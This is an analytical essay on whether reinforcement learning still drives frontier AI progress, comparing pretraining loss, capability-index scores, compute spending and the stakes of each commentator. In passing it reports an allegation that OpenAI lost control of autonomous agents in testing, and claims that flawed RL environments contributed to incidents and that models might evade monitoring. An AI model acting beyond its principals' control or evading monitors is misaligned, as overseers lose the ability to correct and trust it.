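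Only part of Anthropic's spending on computing power is available for training. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing power for R&D in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Most R&D computing power goes to experiments and other work rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that final runs took about 12% of R&D computing spending at the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its video models, and that OpenAI's share was similar. This supports You's caveat about research costs.

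Anthropic could therefore probably afford one more tenfold increase in RL on a typical 2026 model, unless its RL is nearly as inefficient as DeepSeek's was. It could afford a second only if RL is still a small part of the training run or becomes much cheaper.

That is more room than Ord's account suggests. If a typical run is a third as large as outsiders thought and the split between pretraining and RL is the same, each further increase in RL takes a third as much compute and is therefore easier to afford. However, in a smaller run, RL can grow less before it adds substantially to the total. RL of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be only a sixth of pretraining that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would be half the total of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

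The disclosure casts doubt on Amodei's forecast that RL spending would soon reach billions. If a whole run costs around $200 million, the RL stage can't have cost billions unless it used the chips at least ten times less efficiently than pretraining. A company that spends $10 billion a quarter could have paid for a larger RL stage on most of its models. Perhaps it lacked good tasks or time, or found that experiments improved its models more for the same money. This is mild evidence that another tenfold increase in RL was not the best available use of computing power in 2026. But Kaplan's explanation also fits. If better algorithms deliver the same improvement with less computing power, a small run doesn't mean that larger ones would no longer help.

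The total computing power for one RL run may also understate how much RL went into a model. SemiAnalysis reports that developers save rollouts from earlier RL runs and use them in the mid-training of later models. The later model then benefits from computing power that a developer would normally count toward an older one. McCandlish's clarification covers the RL stage of each model but leaves unclear how Anthropic counts these reused rollouts.

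## What the models released since 2024 show

Leading developers release models far larger than those in open experiments and train them with methods outsiders have never seen. These models are harder to learn from, though, because a new model usually differs from the last in its pretraining, RL and reasoning length at once. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of many of their models, so outsiders can now compare the abilities of models whose pretraining was about equally good.

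### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan made this comparison in December 2026, in his reply to Pachocki's proposal for a limit on loss. He set each model's loss against its score on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. An online guide, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that the index uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing. In its standard form, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

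$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program estimates all of these values together from a large table of results. A model therefore doesn't have to take every test, and models from different years can share a scale even if no single test suits them all. Epoch AI's scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

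机器之心 reports these figures from Kaplan's charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure them on different text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the index scores also come from different test settings. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public can use them.

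GPT-4o, o1 and o3 probably had the same base model or very similar ones, since their losses are almost identical. Without any noticeable improvement in pretraining, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI improved the pretraining but left out the long reasoning, and the model scored 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

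This is strong evidence that developers found a large source of improvement outside pretraining. Kaplan can't have picked the loss figures for OpenAI's models to suit his case, because they come from OpenAI, whose chief scientist was arguing that loss is important. Kaplan did choose which models to highlight, but the three Claude models show the same pattern.

This is weaker evidence about RL in particular. Kaplan attributes the gains to large-scale RL, but equal loss rules out only better pretraining as the cause. Mid-training may have contributed, because it can prepare a model for maths problems without much effect on its loss on a fixed sample of other text. Ordinary post-training improves models too. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which did not use long reasoning, still scored about 3 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reasoning models also benefit from thinking for much longer before they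 answer.

### The share that came from longer thinking

Ord analyzed the first reasoning models and found a notable improvement at a fixed length of reasoning, and a much larger one when the models reasoned about 30 times longer.

OpenAI's AIME results give a rough idea of the proportions. GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, so the odds of success rose about 21-fold. On OpenAI's chart for thinking time, each tenfold increase multiplied the odds by about 4. If o1 reasoned 30 times longer than GPT-4o, that chart implies that the extra length multiplied the odds by

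$$4^{\log_{10} 30} \approx 7.8$$

which leaves a factor of about 2.7 for better reasoning at the same length. On a logarithmic scale, longer thinking would account for about two thirds of the gain. This is only an illustration, since the factor of 30 comes from Ord's example and OpenAI has not published the figure for o1. It also applies a slope measured on o1 to a comparison that starts with GPT-4o.

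Splitting o1's improvement between RL and long reasoning matters for cost, but it is less useful for deciding how much credit RL deserves. The two depend on each other, and removing either would eliminate most of the improvement, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* rejects the view that progress depends mainly on spending ever more to run the models. In the discussion of that essay, a reader proposed checking whether the cost of running a model doubles faster than METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. This test is sensible because a task that takes a person twice as long also costs about twice as much in wages. If running costs grow no faster than the time horizon, the model stays as affordable relative to human labor as before.

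### A jump and then a faster trend

If RL only made long reasoning possible, ability should jump once and then go back to improving at its old pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to a certain date and checked how well each predicted the next six months. It then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

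On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain, but a single straight line from 2023 onward did clearly worse.

The steeper trend is good evidence against the idea that reasoning models brought only a one-time gain. It doesn't show that RL will keep improving models at that rate. Developers were increasing RL computing power tenfold every few months during this period, at little extra cost. If the trend depended on those cheap increases, it would slow when they ended. Epoch AI also points out that developers started using more RL and more computing power per answer at about the same time as models started producing reasoning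 tokens, so its data can't separate the effects of the three changes.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code for each task and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers train for. This may mean that RL helped mainly where developers applied it. But the WeirdML data includes only about a year of models from before the change, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of maths and programming, where a program can check the answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

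The timing also doesn't quite match OpenAI's release of o1. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score nearly doubled from April 2024, five months before the release. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which is a closer match. With so few models on each side of the break, the date could easily be wrong by several months.

In a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous AI blogger nostalgebraist argues that the speed-up of 2024 was a speed-up at OpenAI. OpenAI's models then led the field, so its trend and the overall trend were nearly the same. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests that it may be the effect of large-scale RL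 for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

If that is right, each company's progress sped up once, when it began to use RL on a large scale, and then continued along a roughly straight line. This would be stronger evidence for RL as the cause than a single break in the overall trend, because progress would have sped up after the same decision at two companies. But Anthropic was also improving its pretraining, which may account for part of the speed-up. Its models' loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

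### Pretraining begins to improve again

Ord expected most later gains to come from inference scaling, partly because pretraining seemed to have stalled. The data that Pachocki published in November 2026 shows that Ord was right about OpenAI in the period he looked at. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-4o and o3 were hardly better than GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, almost three years after GPT-4, still differed little from it. It concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for the larger GPT-4.5.

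Then the loss began to fall quickly, starting with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an internal model from November 2026 reached 0.732. Cotra and Denain worked with Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, to fit two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of 4 to 10 times. At the old rate, going from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken more than six years.

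These numbers are easier to interpret as probabilities. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's measure uses natural logarithms. A loss of L therefore means that the model gave the correct next token an average probability of e^(−L) (strictly, the geometric mean).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
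| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

GPT-6.2 Astra improves on GPT-4o about twice as much as GPT-4o improved on GPT-3.5. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

The progress of 2026 therefore can't be evidence about RL alone. Raschka reads the data as confirming that pretraining never plateaued and only received less attention than RL. That overstates the progress of OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025, whose loss hardly moved, although GPT-4.5 shows that a developer willing to pay for further improvement could get it. He also regrets that the chart doesn't plot loss against training compute. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

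Better pretraining may also make RL more productive, as it did in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues. If the same is true of leading models, some of the gains in 2026 came from pretraining and RL together. As Millidge suggested, RL could then keep improving a better base model after its gains on the old one had levelled off.

### Explanations for the faster fall in loss

The simplest explanation, given by the forum user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work. The company was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud arrived close to the point where METR's two lines meet. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which left time for at least one more large training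 run, since outsiders estimate that such runs take three to four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and used computing power that it previously couldn't use well. gw is not certain of this explanation but would hold it until another proves better.

Anthropic's loss curve provides a partial test, because Anthropic had no such gap to make up. Its loss fell fairly steadily from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or about 0.043 a year, which is roughly twice as fast, compared with seven times as fast at OpenAI. Even this probably overstates the change, because the last model is unreleased and developers' internal models are ahead of their public ones. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet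 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view after Anthropic published the curve. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, and that part of the difference may be due to how flat OpenAI's curve had been.

A backlog therefore explains the difference between the two companies well, but not why Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster. Both companies may have found better methods or put more computing power into pretraining, and AI systems that help with research could have sped up work at both. The published data don't show which of these causes was responsible. The cause matters for future progress because a company can use up a backlog only once, whereas help from AI could keep growing. Pachocki expects that many fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027.

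More fundamentally, Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The sample also consists entirely of OpenAI's own code. A developer that put more code into its training data would lower its loss on such a sample more than on other text.

Another possible problem is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has about twice as many different tokens and usually needs fewer of them for the same text, so each token covers more text and is harder to predict. If it used 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old scale, a larger improvement on GPT-4's 0.91 than the chart shows. This could make the years from 2023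 to 2025 look flatter than they were. It can't explain the drop in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in a way that reduced the loss.

Anthropic measured its loss separately, on different text, and still saw a somewhat faster decline, which makes it less likely that the whole acceleration is an artifact. The factor of seven is much less certain than the improvement in pretraining.

### Why ability did not speed up as much

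Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows the break one might expect if pretraining at OpenAI had suddenly begun improving several times faster. In a research note of 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered a possible explanation. According to Techkoll, they think a model's results depend on both its base model and how effectively it uses a long output, and that the balance between the two has varied over time among OpenAI's models. Using many tokens well can raise benchmark scores even if the loss barely changes. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note has had less review than its research reports.

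The explanation fits Kaplan's table. Between GPT-4o and o3, the base model stayed about the same while OpenAI trained it to reason at length. In 2026, the base model improved quickly. Overall ability could have risen steadily throughout if improvements in the base model replaced reasoning training as the source of progress.

If ability rose at the same rate as before while pretraining contributed much more, RL and longer reasoning must have contributed less than they did in 2024 and 2025, as the skeptics expected. That would be the best evidence so far that the returns to RL have declined at a leading developer.

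However, this inference requires converting loss into points on the index, and the conversion is unreliable. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra alone would have added about 50 points. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index, only 27 points above o3. Taken literally, these figures lead to the absurd conclusion that everything OpenAI did after pretraining, including RL, made the model 23 points worse.

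Several explanations are possible. Some of GPT-4.5's 10-point gain may have come from better post-training. A lower loss may also help a model that already reasons at length less than it helped one that answered at once, since lower loss and longer reasoning can fix the same mistakes. Ord could also be right to doubt the measurements, in which case pretraining improved less than the chart suggests. Finally, the size of a point on the index depends on the statistical model and the choice of benchmarks, so the 10 points between 127 and 137 may not represent the same amount of ability as the 10 points between 165 and 175.

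The steady trend in the index is therefore fairly weak evidence that RL has been contributing less at OpenAI since early 2026.

### Did cheap RL scaling end after one more jump?

Ord's forecast of October 2025, which he soon loosened slightly, was that RL might bring one more jump in reasoning ability before cheap scaling ended. The best test at OpenAI comes from the months right after the forecast, before its pretraining began to improve. Epoch AI gives these scores on the public version of the ECI:

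| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |

OpenAI's best score rose 4.8 points between October and December, compared with 3.2 points in the six months before. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro don't overlap, so the difference between their scores is probably real. Because OpenAI's pretraining loss was still close to GPT-4's, most of the gain must have come from mid-training, RL, longer thinking or other changes after pretraining. Both "Pro" models use extra computing power for each answer, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the newer one uses more than the older one.

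This looks like the further jump that Ord expected. It shows that in the autumn of 2025 OpenAI could still improve its models without better pretraining. But Ord's forecast was about cost as well as ability, and nobody outside the company knows how much more RL went into GPT-5.2. The gain could have taken a tenfold increase in RL, or a much smaller one with better training tasks. The later rows can't settle the matter, because GPT-5.3 and its successors also benefited from better pretraining.

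Anthropic's 2026 models allow a later test. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts, in order of loss.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
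| Internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.1 came about two months after Fable 5 and scored 4.7 points higher, although its loss was almost the same. Fable 5.2 beat the internal model from August by 3.6 points at nearly equal loss, and Opus 5.5 beat that model despite a worse loss. Anthropic was evidently still finding substantial gains outside pretraining in the second half of 2026. OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, or about 4 points every two months. By this crude measure, progress at equal loss was about as fast at Anthropic in the summer of 2026 as it had been at OpenAI when reasoning models were new.

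The comparison covers just two models and a short interval, and index scores have a margin of error of a few points. Fable 5.1 may also produce longer reasoning than Fable 5. Still, gains of this size at a constant loss would be surprising if RL had been nearly exhausted by 2026. These gains are the best public sign that the stages after pretraining kept improving leading models well past the point where Ord thought cheap scaling might end.

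The rest of Anthropic's progress coincided with better pretraining. From Fable 5.1 to the internal model of November, the score rose by 11.7 points while the loss fell by 0.023, and there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from RL. So Ord's forecast has not clearly failed. He expected that further gains from RL alone would soon become too expensive, which is compatible with rapid overall progress if pretraining supplied much of it. But he was wrong to infer that progress would then rely on longer thinking, because he left out the possibility that pretraining would recover.

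In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project write that it is plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. They add that it is unclear how much further progress in post-training depends on better base models. A developer could test this by continuing RL on one of its 2026 base models for a year without replacing it, but companies in close competition have little reason to hold back a better base model for an experiment.

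## What each side stands to gain

Developers could settle much of the dispute with data they already have, but they keep most of it private. Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust people with a stake in the answer. Someone who profits from a claim may still be right, but the motive matters when nobody else can check the claim.

Bayes' rule shows how much it matters. On hearing a statement, a listener should multiply the odds that it is true by

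$$\frac{P(\text{speaker makes the statement, if it is true})}{P(\text{speaker makes the statement, if it is false})}$$

Suppose a developer that wants to reassure investors would say RL is still working well 90% of the time if it were, and 60% of the time if it weren't. The statement is 1.5 times as likely if true, so a listener who thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true would raise that to 60%. Now suppose a statement would hurt the speaker, who would make it 40% of the time if it were true and 4% if it were false. It is 10 times as likely if true, so it would raise a 50% chance to 91%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a damaging admission deserves more weight than a convenient claim. The speaker's motive hardly matters if a listener can check the facts directly.

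### Developers need money and staff

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. Anthropic plans to sell new shares, and some existing shareholders will sell theirs and keep the proceeds, so both would gain from a high share price.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company had $131 billion on hand and took in $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter. At that rate, the commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue, so Anthropic needs to keep growing fast. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and that the commitments would squeeze its profit margins if demand slowed. OpenAI's spending on computing power gives it a similar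 need for growth.

Both companies therefore benefit if investors believe that more computing power will keep producing better models. But this gives them less reason to exaggerate about RL in particular than it may seem, because the same chips can do pretraining or run finished models for customers. Even if Ord is right that most further gains will come from longer thinking, developers will need enormous numbers of chips. Investors should still prefer that RL keep working, because longer thinking makes every query more expensive.

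Developers also compete for researchers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of a specific responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. A good reputation for safety therefore helps a developer hire, which is relevant to the disclosures of late 2026. A developer that admitted its main recent method was nearly exhausted would probably also find it harder to recruit.

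### The "early" claim and export controls

Amodei's January 2025 claim that RL was early in its scaling came in an essay supporting export controls on chips. After discussing how DeepSeek had trained its models, he called everything so far "just a preamble" to the topic of export controls.

DeepSeek's success sent Nvidia's share price down by about 17% and seemed to weaken the case for chip export controls. If good reasoning models were cheap to make, restricting exports might achieve little, and American companies might not need to spend so much on chips.

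The claim about RL addressed both worries because it implied that DeepSeek's low costs were a temporary result of RL being new. As companies scaled up RL, they would need far more computing power. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. China's ability to get millions of chips would then be crucial.

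The argument depends on RL being cheap at first and expensive later. Amodei had an obvious interest in making the first claim, but it has held up well, since the cost of R1-Zero's RL was within the range he had given.

The second part, that RL budgets would soon reach billions of dollars, is more doubtful given the small training runs behind most Claude models of 2026. That forecast strengthened the case for export controls more than the claim about early spending did, and outsiders could not check it at the time. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and he gave no figure for Anthropic's spending on RL.

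Amodei had argued for stronger export controls a few weeks before he made the claim, and before DeepSeek released R1. In the essay, he therefore appears to be using a technical fact to defend a policy he already supported. That is a reason to examine his forecast closely, but not to think he made up the fact.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

OpenAI left the numbers off the computing-power axes of its first o1 charts, and no leading developer has published what it spends on RL for each model. Even pretraining loss was secret until recently. Kaplan writes that developers rarely share such data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked its loss privately since at least 2019, about seven years before publishing it.

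This secrecy may be only weak evidence for skeptics that RL has stalled, because a developer also has good reason to hide a curve that is still rising steeply. Competitors could use it to decide where to invest. If a company would keep its curve secret 90% of the time when the results were good and 95% when they were bad, its silence would multiply the odds of bad results by only 1.06.

The more serious problem is that developers choose what to publish. A company that ran ten experiments and saw five of them level off could publish only the other five. Outsiders would then see only rising curves, all of them accurate. The published curves show that RL can keep improving a model over a long run, but not how often this happens.

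Independent researchers can't easily afford training runs as large as the developers'. Even the ScaleRL study used about $800,000 of computing power at $2 per GPU-hour, while a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly 250 times as much. The public evidence is therefore mostly large runs that developers chose to report and small runs that may not resemble them.

Outside evaluators with access to internal data might get around this. In his November essay, Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators", who have access similar to employees'. Such an evaluator could confirm the shape of an RL curve without publishing details that would help competitors. The public may still see little of the evidence. The published version of METR's report on Anthropic is redacted, and Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects, without inside information, that the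 full version already contained loss figures like OpenAI's.

### What OpenAI gains from a limit on loss

The disclosures of late 2026 came out of an argument about whether to slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data along with his proposal for common limits.

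Pachocki acknowledges that the data shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures urgent enough to outweigh this. The limits could also set OpenAI back considerably. He expects new transformative abilities once loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, and OpenAI's internal model from November was already at 0.732. If developers set the first limit at 0.70 and loss kept falling at its 2026 rate, OpenAI would reach that limit in about two and a half months.

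The proposal has advantages for OpenAI too. The chart promotes the company by showing how quickly its pretraining is improving. A limit on loss alone would leave OpenAI free to scale RL, although Pachocki wants the limits to depend on "other measurements" as well. OpenAI also had reason to show that it was being careful, because California's attorney general had sued it six days earlier. The Rupture Brief reports the allegation that OpenAI lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing.

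OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, described another apparent sacrifice on 30 November, writing that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier. A sacrifice makes a speaker more believable only if someone can confirm it, so this statement deserves less weight than the loss data, which competitors can use.

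### What Anthropic gains from stressing RL

On the same day, Don't Worry About the Vase urged Anthropic to publish its own loss data and complained that the company preferred tests of ability but had not named a specific alternative to loss. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve four days later. His main evidence was that RL can make a model much more capable without changing its loss, which is also a good argument for the tests of ability that Anthropic prefers.

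凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss. Such a limit would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. A developer could also easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as good. Kaplan thinks the resulting shift to RL may carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. He wants developers to track loss along with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

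Anthropic had a more direct reason to worry about a common limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. A limit of 0.70 that ignored this difference would have stopped Anthropic before its first Claude model, which had a loss of 0.313 on the company's own measure. Nobody is proposing such a limit, but any fair one would require the two companies to agree on how to convert between their measures, and each would benefit from a conversion that favored its own models.

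A limit on ability, the kind Kaplan's argument favors, wouldn't obviously suit Anthropic better. Fable 5.2 scores 3 points above OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's own index, so a limit based on that index would restrict Anthropic first, though the high score may help it sell Claude.

Outsiders can also check part of his evidence, since OpenAI published its loss figures and o3 scores nearly the same on Epoch AI's public index as on Anthropic's. Kaplan's motive is therefore a poor reason to doubt that o3 improved greatly without better pretraining, though it is a better reason to be careful about how much of the improvement he credits to RL.

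凤凰网 also reports that Kaplan says there is evidence that flawed RL environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic is about to sell shares and gains little from linking its training methods to incidents, so this admission is probably true. But it also supports Kaplan's argument that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward something more dangerous.

### Telling investors and governments the same thing

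Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) argues that the AI industry shouldn't regulate itself. He notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic, his company, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help the leading company stay ahead. Responding to general suspicion about Anthropic's motives, Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

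Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The filing's emphasis for investors differs somewhat from that of Amodei's November essay, which proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

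These positions can be consistent, because a company may want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. Both also depend on AI improving quickly, which makes the shares attractive and regulation seem urgent. Anthropic's leaders describe fast progress to both investors and governments, but this is only weak evidence that progress is fast, since they benefit when both believe them.

A binding limit would change this, because developers that now want to look as advanced as possible would have a reason to look less advanced as they approached it. Kaplan raises this problem for loss, but it would be just as serious for RL curves if a future agreement relied on them. Evidence about RL that developers publish after such an agreement could therefore be biased in the opposite direction from their 2025 statements. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that companies would spend the waiting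 time finding better ways to train models.

### The outsiders' interests

Ord published his essay on the information efficiency of RL with Oxford AIGI, a research group on AI governance. His conclusions matter for policy because a limit on pretraining would restrain most future progress in training if RL is nearly exhausted, but if it isn't, developers could get around the limit by doing more RL. His reputation is also at stake because he forecast that cheap RL scaling would soon end.

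Ord's interests matter less than Amodei's because Ord shows his calculations and takes his data from published charts. Readers checked the calculations, and he accepted a correction to his argument about information. His later suspicion that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve comes from how the loss was measured deserves more caution. It would be convenient for him if pretraining hadn't really recovered, because his forecast left out the possibility of a recovery. But OpenAI's change of tokenizer is a good reason for doubt, whatever Ord's interests.

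Patel has argued publicly that RL environments are a poor route to human-like learning, so he too has a position to defend. He also has a commercial tie that would favor the opposite view, because Labelbox, which sells RL tasks and environments, sponsored his February 2026 interview with Amodei, published as *We are near the end of the exponential*. Patel still used the interview to ask why companies were building such environments at all. The sponsorship does not appear to have softened his questions, at least on this subject.

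Several other participants would benefit commercially if their views were right:

- Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, would benefit if customers and investors lost faith in today's language models.
- If research ideas start to matter more than scale, it will be easier for newer companies such as Sutskever's to compete with the largest developers.
- If RL generalizes poorly, a specialised company such as Cursor, where Nair works, has a better chance against general-purpose models.
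- Scale AI would attract more customers if other companies believed, as it does, that most training is moving to RL.

These people may not have formed their views for commercial reasons. Sutton had argued for learning from experience long before he founded Oak Lab, and people often join or start companies because of what they already believe. The interests of these people also differ too much to explain why they all doubt that scaling today's methods is enough.

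Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill also work for AI companies, so they aren't neutral, though their comments don't all favor one side. SemiAnalysis is harder to assess because outsiders can't look up how much Google spends on post-training. Readers of its low estimate have to rely on the firm's judgment, much as they rely on Amodei's.

| Claim | Who can check it | What the speaker gains if people believe it | What is public |
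|---|---|---|---|
| RL spending was small in early 2025 (Amodei) | Each developer for itself, and outsiders for DeepSeek | An explanation of DeepSeek's success that supports export controls | DeepSeek's training details, but not Anthropic's RL budget |
| Scores rise steadily with RL on many kinds of task (Amodei, in the interview with Patel) | Anthropic, and evaluators if it shows them the curves | Investors' confidence in spending on chips | Some curves from other companies, but none from Anthropic |
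| RL adds abilities that loss doesn't measure (Kaplan) | Outsiders in part, using OpenAI's loss data and public test scores | Support for limits based on ability | Loss and index scores, but not the separate effect of RL |
| Loss is a good basis for common limits (Pachocki) | Each developer, on its own text | Influence over a shared standard and credit for caution | Loss for 13 OpenAI models |
| Further RL will soon cost too much (Ord) | Anyone for the arithmetic, but only developers for current models | Influence on policy and a successful forecast | The full calculation |
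| Building RL environments is a poor route to human-like learning (Patel) | Nobody conclusively yet | A stronger reputation as an analyst | His arguments and his sponsor |
| Agents that learn from experience will overtake language models (Sutton and Javed) | Oak Lab, once it has a working system | Support for their company | Their arguments, but no working system |
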